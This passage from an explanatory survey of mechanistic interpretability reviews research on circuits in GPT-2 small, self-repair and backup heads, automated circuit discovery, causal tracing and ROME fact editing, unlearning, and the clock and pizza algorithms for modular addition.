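The explanation also suggested that if the model rules out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should make it fail more often. With "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4 per cent of sentences. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was only 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence was not what caused the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend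 to the second "Mary" in these sentences, which their earlier analysis had not covered.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, although the researchers had expected it to make the task impossible. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, other heads had become the main contributors. They selected eight of these as backup name movers. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, but the others differ, and one even tends to copy "John".

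The negative name movers account for part of the recovery. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues found in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that these heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers have already written "Mary" into the residual stream. Replacing that input with its ABC value made the negative heads attend almost equally to "Mary" and "John". Ablating the name movers therefore also weakens the heads that oppose them.

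Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup behaviour came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled this out as a general explanation by finding similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the predicted word, with every other layer held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation might also disrupt later layers.

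Later attention layers had increased their contributions. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading word's score, lowered it less when an attention layer no longer promoted that word. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues point out that such ablations never occur in normal use, so the robustness looks like a waste of parameters. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks components and so favours backups, but they did not test this.

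Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where DE is the head's direct effect on the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

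Some of this repair, perhaps 30 per cent, does not involve other heads or MLPs at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number $S'$ and scales up everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the change is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

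Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2 per cent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Knocking out several heads together can reveal their importance when self-repair hides it, but a researcher first has to guess which heads to group. Wang and colleagues could group the three name movers because they already knew that these heads had the same function.

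### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the circuit by hand took many rounds of patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced an algorithm, ACDC, to automate the search. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLPs. An edge connects two nodes if one reads what the other has written to the residual stream. The graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges.

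ACDC starts with the whole graph $G$ and works from the output back to the input. At each node it tries removing every incoming edge in turn, which means giving that edge its activation from the corrupted prompt. Let $H$ be the graph that remains so far and $H_{\text{new}}$ the same graph without the edge. ACDC deletes the edge permanently if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

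The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the remaining graph's predicted probabilities are from the whole model's. A higher threshold $\tau$ leaves a smaller circuit.

In one test, GPT-2 small completed sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the next number should be greater than 17. The ACDC algorithm kept 68 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. On indirect object identification, it recovered much of the known circuit but tended to miss the negative name movers. These heads lower the logit difference, so the algorithm can drop them when it is set to keep that difference high. When it used KL divergence instead, it found them only at very small thresholds.

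Deleting edges one at a time also causes a problem when parts are redundant. In the "a OR b" system, ACDC would delete whichever part it tested first, since the other still works, and then have to keep the other, so the result would depend on the order of testing. Order did affect the outcome in one of the algorithm's published tests.

ACDC is slow because every edge needs its own run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes in each activation. If $e$ is the activation on an edge and $L$ is the output measure, the estimate is

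$$L(e_{\text{corr}}) - L(e_{\text{clean}}) \approx (e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two forward runs supply the clean and corrupted activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge. The KL divergence from the clean model cannot be the output measure, because it is at its minimum of zero in the clean run and so all its gradients there are zero.

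Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges by the size of this estimate and kept the highest. Averaged over three tasks, the resulting circuits matched those found by hand better than ACDC's did. But the individual estimates were not very accurate. On a task about Python documentation, they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects and were about twice as large as those effects. The ranking may be good enough to recover a circuit even when the estimates are poor. The circuits found by hand are also imperfect, so matching them is an uncertain standard.

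The estimates fail when the output does not change in a straight line. Suppose the output is $e^2$ and patching changes $e$ from 1 to 0. The true change is −1, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is −2. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for curvature:

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla L\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. In the example, the correction adds ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 and gives exactly −1. Real networks also have higher-order terms, which the correction omits, so some error remains.

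Researchers can judge how far to trust the original estimate by the relative size of the correction. They can therefore screen every component with little computation and correct only the suspect ones. The curvature that matters comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that it is almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the patched component itself, which earlier fixes had used. On a model with 8 billion parameters, applying their correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent.

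### How the circuit changes with the method

Even exact patching gives results that depend on the experimenter's choices. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their averages over ABC sentences and found a faithfulness gap of 0.46. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues repeated some of the tests on this circuit in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026). They replaced the same heads' outputs at every position with their values on single ABC sentences and found a gap of 1.44.

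The choice of contrasting sentence also affects which heads appear important. Researchers often swap the two names throughout, giving "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that none of the four induction heads would be in the top 26 if heads were ranked by their effect in this comparison. With ABC sentences, the induction head 5.5 ranks second. The swapped sentence still repeats a name in the same two positions, so the output of heads that signal the position of the repetition changes little.

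The choice of output measure has less predictable effects. ACDC did worse on indirect object identification when it optimised the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, but it did well on the Python task with that task's own measure. ACDC recovered the circuits of some small artificial transformers perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, and poorly when it used corrupted activations, even though zeros are usually the cruder choice.

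Circuits can also change when a researcher changes only the sample of prompts. A 2025 variance analysis by Méloux and colleagues found that gradient-based scores vary widely from one input to another and also vary with the settings of the search method. Other researchers traced a separate circuit for each indirect object identification prompt and found that the circuits fall into several families.

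If two searches produce different circuits, the model might be using different mechanisms, or the searches might have found different parts of one redundant mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tried to distinguish these cases. In their main task, copying, the model has to predict D after "A B C D … A B C". They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a control mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

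The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. However, circuits found on one band generally worked on the others, which suggests they were not specialised. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another without disrupting the copying. Even repeated searches within the same band gave different circuits that performed the same task.

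This negative result might just mean that the tests are insensitive. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. Direct ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the analysis that had given the negative result detected the difference. It could still have missed very small differences in the copying experiment, or specialisation at particular token positions.

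They also found that a common shortcut in testing circuits inflates the results. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections, so much of a circuit's apparent success in such tests may come from connections outside it.

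### What a patching effect contains

Redundant parts are one case of a more general problem. The effect of patching a component depends on the state of everything else. Take an output that depends on two parts:

$$f(a,b) = a + b + ab$$

Let both parts be 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The clean output is 3 and the corrupted output is 0. Patching the clean value of a into the corrupted run raises the output from 0 to $f(1,0) = 1$, an effect of 1. Corrupting a in the clean run lowers it from 3 to $f(0,1) = 1$, an effect of 2. The difference is the interaction:

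$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 3 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 1$$

When b is 1, the term $ab$ makes a count twice. Corrupting a in the clean run removes both its own contribution and the joint one. The same is true of b, so the two separate effects add up to 4, although the total change is only 3. The interaction is −1 for "a OR b" and 1 for "a AND b", the same values the interaction measure gave in the evolved agents.

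Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that the same decomposition holds in transformers. For a single head, b is everything that reaches later layers without passing through that head, including the rest of the residual stream. The effect of corrupting the head in the clean run equals the head's effect on its own in the corrupted run plus the interaction. The interaction disappears if the later computation is linear, or if changing the sentence leaves either the head or b unchanged. It is therefore small when the two sentences are nearly alike.

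They measured these quantities for every head on 1,000 pairs of original and ABC sentences. Positive numbers mean that the head favours the right name:

| Head | Role | Restored in corrupted run | Corrupted in clean run | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
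| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Of the model's 144 attention heads, head 9.9 has the largest effect when restored alone but only the twelfth largest when corrupted alone, because the rest of the model compensates. Head 9.6 is also a name mover, but corrupting it slightly improves the model's performance, so a researcher who relied on that test would conclude that the head is harmful.

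Restoring heads one at a time has the opposite weakness, missing nearly all the heads that detect the repetition. An ABC sentence does not contain "Mary", so a restored signal about where "John" was repeated cannot make the name movers copy "Mary". A name mover's restored output already contains "Mary", so it has an effect without the other heads. Neither ranking alone would have recovered the circuit. The correlation between the two rankings of all the heads was only 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

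Vaidyanathan and colleagues also re-examined the backup heads by comparing their effects before and after ablating the name movers. The effect of head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. Head 11.2 changes from hurting the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, including 10.10, have about the same effect before and after. Wang and colleagues had selected heads that contributed strongly after the ablation, so their selection could include heads that contributed just as strongly before it.

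When heads work in sequence, corrupting one can reduce the effect of corrupting another. Corrupting induction head 5.5 normally reduces the model's performance by 1.08, but by only about 0.58 if S-inhibition head 8.6 is already corrupted, because 8.6 is one of the heads that pass on 5.5's signal. Researchers cannot tell from a single head's interaction score which other heads it depends on, so they have to test pairs or groups.

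Interactions between groups also complicate faithfulness. Corrupting the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. These heads shift the model towards "Mary" when the circuit is working and towards "John" when it is not.

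## Language models that recall facts

In the name task, the answer is already in the sentence and GPT-2 small only has to copy it. The prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" does not contain the answer "Seattle", so a model has to get it from its weights. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores such facts. They tested the location they found by rewriting weights there, for example to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. The rewriting worked very well, but later research showed that its success is weak evidence about where the model had stored the original fact.

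### Tracing one fact

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses random noise as the corruption. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", at the model's input. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, so "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
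3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but set one activation, at one token and one layer, back to its clean value. Everything after it runs as usual.

The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle". An activation's indirect effect is how much of that loss we recover by restoring it.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced a nearly identical prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 92.3 per cent in the clean run and 0.1 per cent with noise, a total effect of 92.2 percentage points. If restoring an activation raised the probability to 46.2 per cent, it would recover half of that effect.

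Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure for every token and layer on 1,000 facts. The average total effect was 18.6 points. Restoring activations helped most at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. In the second case, the token in this example is "le", because the model splits "Needle" in two. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. Restoring only MLP outputs at this token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

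Meng and colleagues also restored early states while holding that token's MLP outputs at their noised values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The MLPs in between therefore seem essential to processing the subject. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add its memorized properties to the residual stream, and that attention later copies the relevant information to the end of the prompt.

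### How the settings change the map

The peak in the middle layers depends partly on how the researchers made the map. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) traced facts in the same model but replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", instead of adding noise. The clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. The peak with noise was two to five times as high as the peak with a replaced subject, depending on the other settings.

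Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. They found some evidence for this in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the name movers attended to the other name as selectively as they normally attend to the right one. With noise, the name movers split their attention, giving 26 per cent to one name and 21 per cent to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads repaired the logit difference fully after a replacement but only about halfway after noise, so the noise had apparently damaged more than the information about the name. Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that results from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gives the sharper peak.

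The measured effect also depends on how many layers are restored together. To measure MLP effects, Meng and colleagues restored a window of several neighbouring layers. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums, and single layers showed only a weak peak. Restoring a whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between its layers, or the layers may do something jointly that none does alone. Under either explanation, the effect should be attributed to the whole window rather than to its central layer.

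The output measure can even change which token looks most important. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the last subject token by the total effect at the tokens in the middle of the subject:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When the prompt is corrupted with noise and the effect is measured by logit difference, the middle tokens matter more than the last one. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the name task, replacing the second name left the right name with a probability of only 0.03, so restoring a negative name mover could not lower it by more than that. As a result, the method missed one of the two negative name movers. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens where possible instead of adding noise, using the logit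 difference, and trying single layers before windows of several layers.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

Meng and colleagues used their map to design an edit called rank-one model editing (ROME). An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a non-linear function, produces a list of neuron activations $k$, and the second, $W$, turns them into the MLP's output $v = Wk$. One can therefore treat $W$ as a memory that returns the value $v$ when given the key $k$. The edit changes $W$ so that the key for the Space Needle, $k_*$, returns a new value $v_*$, which makes the model answer "Paris".

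To get $k_*$, the researchers average the neuron activations at the last subject token over texts in which different random words precede the subject. To get $v_*$, they search for an MLP output that makes "Paris" likely but hardly changes how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

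where $C$ describes how keys vary and overlap in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ turns the fraction into 1, so $\hat Wk_* = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat Wk - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

The fraction measures how much $k$ overlaps with $k_*$. Suppose keys had only two numbers, $C$ were the identity matrix and $k_*$ were (1, 0). The key (0, 1) would be unaffected, while (0.6, 0.8) would get 60 per cent of the change. The real $C$ steers the edit away from directions that are common in ordinary text, which limits the damage to other memories. The added matrix is "rank one", meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this regularity to detect the edited layer.

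Meng and colleagues tested the edit on 7,500 false statements. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in virtually all cases, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the correct answer had the higher probability 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered that figure to 40.4 per cent. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described him as a physician in other contexts too, while its description of the physicist Robert Millikan stayed the same. But the edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its answer when prompted for Seattle's landmark.

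When the researchers tried the edit at every combination of layer and token, it worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers. This matched the tracing results, and they took the match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

That agreement was between averages over many facts. If tracing locates a fact, edits should also work better at the layers where tracing finds that particular fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. ROME normally edits its layer 6, but tracing pointed to quite different layers for many of the facts, including layers 16 to 20. They scored an edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

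$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the score, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 per cent, and the two together explained 94.8 per cent.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits to the last layer work less well. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests the choice of layer explained 58.5 per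 cent of the variance on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment.

Tracing still helped to identify which kind of component and which token to edit. But once someone has found a layer that works on average, there is little reason to trace each fact. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, tests edits to a model's moral judgements by applying ROME at a software toolkit's default layer.

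### Storing, carrying and overriding

Editing one layer can override a fact stored in another without removing it. Suppose layer 5 stores a fact in weights that add 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and the residual stream carries the result through the later layers. Restoring the stream at layer 10 then brings the answer back, even though layer 10 stores nothing. Now suppose an edit makes layer 20 add 9 to the logit of "Paris". The model answers "Paris", but layer 5 still adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle".

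Tracing locates activations that carry a fact, and a successful edit shows that changing certain weights can override it, but neither necessarily identifies the weights that store the fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit may also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, a problem known as the subspace illusion.

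Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, showed that a successful edit can mislead researchers about where a behavior is located. An earlier method had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then made the model's answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector to each chosen head's output. The method worked much less well on 16 random heads, which suggested that the chosen heads were special. Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets did about as well as the chosen set, and both did nearly as well as editing all the heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough to get similar results, though none of the five had scored well on the probes. The original comparison had therefore reflected the quality of the edits more than the location of truthfulness.

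### Removing facts

Overriding a fact may be enough to change a model's answer, but not to delete private or dangerous information, because someone might recover what remains. Where a fact is stored could therefore matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove information from a trained model.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that location does matter and that causal tracing finds the wrong location. It tends to select the components that turn a fact into an answer, because they strongly affect the output, and misses the earlier MLPs that look the fact up. To find the lookup layers for facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned those layers to make the model name a different sport for selected athletes.

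Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits to layers chosen by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. This is good evidence that the choice of layers can affect how thoroughly an edit removes a fact. However, the retraining test was informative for only one of their tasks, because in the others relearning was too easy or too hard whichever layers they had edited.

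In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) located weight vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods hardly changed them. This supports the idea that much unlearning only hides information. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

All these studies had to infer where the information was, but in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) chose the location themselves. They taught two models facts about fictitious authors by changing only a random 10 per cent of the vectors that MLP neurons write to the residual stream. Then they tried to remove the facts by changing either those vectors or a different random 10 per cent. Across four unlearning methods, changing the vectors that had been trained on the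 facts did not give a significantly better balance between forgetting these facts and keeping others.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a similar design. They planted invented people's personal details in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than other weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model, compared with 0.915 for a method given the true location. They then retrained the models on other people's details and asked repeatedly for the deleted ones. The method given the true location leaked the fewest email addresses, although one existing method did equally well on numerical data.

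Lee and colleagues did not test recovery through retraining, so the two results are compatible if changing other weights can suppress a fact while leaving it easier to recover. But Boglioni and colleagues' comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because the method with the true location also used a different unlearning algorithm from the other three. To separate the effects of location and algorithm, one could run the same algorithm in both the true region and a random one, as Lee and colleagues did, and then retrain.

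More recent methods no longer rely on tracing alone. *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which removes knowledge of particular people from models that process images and text, combines causal tracing with tests that transplant weights between models. The layers chosen this way proved important for selectively forgetting those people. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) also edits selected MLPs, and finds that editing the model independently for each of several prompts about the same person gives inconsistent results. Requiring the edits to agree made forgetting more effective than it was with earlier methods.

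In both planted-fact studies, the fact is guaranteed to have a compact location, but facts learned in ordinary training may not have one. Boglioni and colleagues therefore suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that developers know in advance what to delete.

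## Small transformers whose whole computation can be read

Each circuit found in GPT-2 explains only one of the model's many behaviours. A small network trained on a single mathematical task has only one behaviour, so researchers can try to explain everything it computes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, the answer to 100 + 21 is 8.

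The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Each number is a separate token, and nothing in the input indicates that 8 comes after 7. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon memorised the training pairs but failed on the test pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

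### Adding numbers as angles

A clock adds modulo 12. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because the hour hand adds angles and full turns make no difference. The transformer does something similar on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, the number $n$ has the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the sines and cosines of their angles.
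2. The attention heads and the MLP add the angles by means of the identities
$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) - \sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb) + \cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb)$$
3. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights compute the cosine of the difference between the angle of the sum and the angle of $c$. With $s = a+b$, this is
$$\cos(w_k(s-c)) = \cos(w_kc)\cos(w_ks) + \sin(w_kc)\sin(w_ks)$$
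4. The network adds up these values over all its frequencies to get the logit of $c$.

Step 2 requires multiplication. An attention head can multiply because its output is an attention weight times the content it copies, and both can vary with the inputs. Two of the four heads multiply this way, while the other two mainly amplify the embeddings.

For 100 + 21 at frequency 14, the number 100 has an angle of 140.2 degrees and 21 has an angle of 216.6 degrees. They add up to 356.8 degrees, which is the angle of 8. By the cosine identity, (−0.768)(−0.802) − (0.640)(−0.597) = 0.998, the cosine of 356.8 degrees.

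One frequency would be enough in principle, since the cosine in step 3 reaches 1 only at the right answer. But some wrong answers come very close. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which give these values for 100 + 21 if all five count equally:

| Answer $c$ | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
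| 7 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 105 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, the answer 0 scores 0.998, almost as much as 8. Adding frequency 35 rules out 0 but not 105, which falls well behind 8 only when frequencies 41 and 52 are added, because all five waves peak together only at 8.

### Evidence from activations, weights and ablations

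Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rise and fall periodically as the inputs change. They then used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves, to measure how much each of 56 possible frequencies contributes to the embedding. Only six contributed noticeably, and later parts of the network used five of those.

The weights also match the formula. The matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Multiples of $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explain between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along these directions.

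For the ablations, the researchers measured the loss, the quantity that training minimises. It is near zero when the network gives the right answer a probability close to 1, and about 4.7 when it spreads its probability evenly over all 113 answers. The intact network had a test loss of 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Keeping only the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the logits was apparently noise. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing evenly.

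They also replaced the logits with a weighted sum of the five waves, and the loss fell again. On its own this is weak evidence, because the formula gives the right answer to every addition problem and would do as well in place of any other network's output. The formula also explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's actual logits, which is more informative.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that Nanda and colleagues compared each step of the algorithm with the matching part of the network separately, so they did not test whether small errors build up when the steps run in sequence. If each of ten steps were wrong on a different 1 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation could fail on 10 per cent. Palumbo and colleagues propose formal criteria that also test the steps in combination.

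### Watching the mechanism form during training

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for it in earlier versions of the network, saved during training. They defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the waves that the algorithm uses remain in the logits. It is low if the algorithm alone can do the task.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those waves. It is low if the network can still answer from memory.

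During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network was memorising, so excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss while restricted loss stayed high. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the network was replacing memorised answers with the algorithm. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but the training and test losses hardly changed. Test loss dropped suddenly only after pass 9,400, as the remains of the memorised solution disappeared.

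The likely cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. Once both solutions fit the training pairs, weight decay favours the one that needs smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok.

So a competence can appear abruptly even though its mechanism develops gradually. But Nanda and colleagues could not have used the measures to forecast the competence, because they had to know which frequencies the finished network would use and had no way to predict when test accuracy would rise.

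### The clock and the pizza

Four more networks trained from different random starting points used the same algorithm, with three or four frequencies each. But Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in architecture can lead to a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Some were ordinary one-layer transformers, and others had fixed attention weights, so that attention could not multiply anything. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers in circles.

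The transformers with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Those with fixed attention used another, which they call the pizza. Instead of adding the angles, a pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(w_k(a-b)/2\big)\,\big(\cos(w_k(a+b)/2),\ \sin(w_k(a+b)/2)\big)$$

For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, much as one might ask which slice a piece of pepperoni lies in. The angle in the formula is half the one it needs. To double it, the network can use the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The logit for $c$ at each frequency then comes to

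$$|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

This is the clock's formula times a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. The factor is near zero when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. A pizza network therefore needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another.

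No test of accuracy could separate the two algorithms, and neither could a plot of the embeddings. Three other tests did:

- In a pizza, the two inputs enter only through their average, so a small change to either embedding has the same effect on the output. In a clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other. The similarity of the two effects was 99 per cent in the network with fixed attention and 33 per cent in the one with ordinary attention.
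- The right answer's logit should depend on $a-b$ in a pizza but not in a clock. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that this difference explains all the variation in the logit, the network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and the other 0.85.
- Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the network with fixed attention. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

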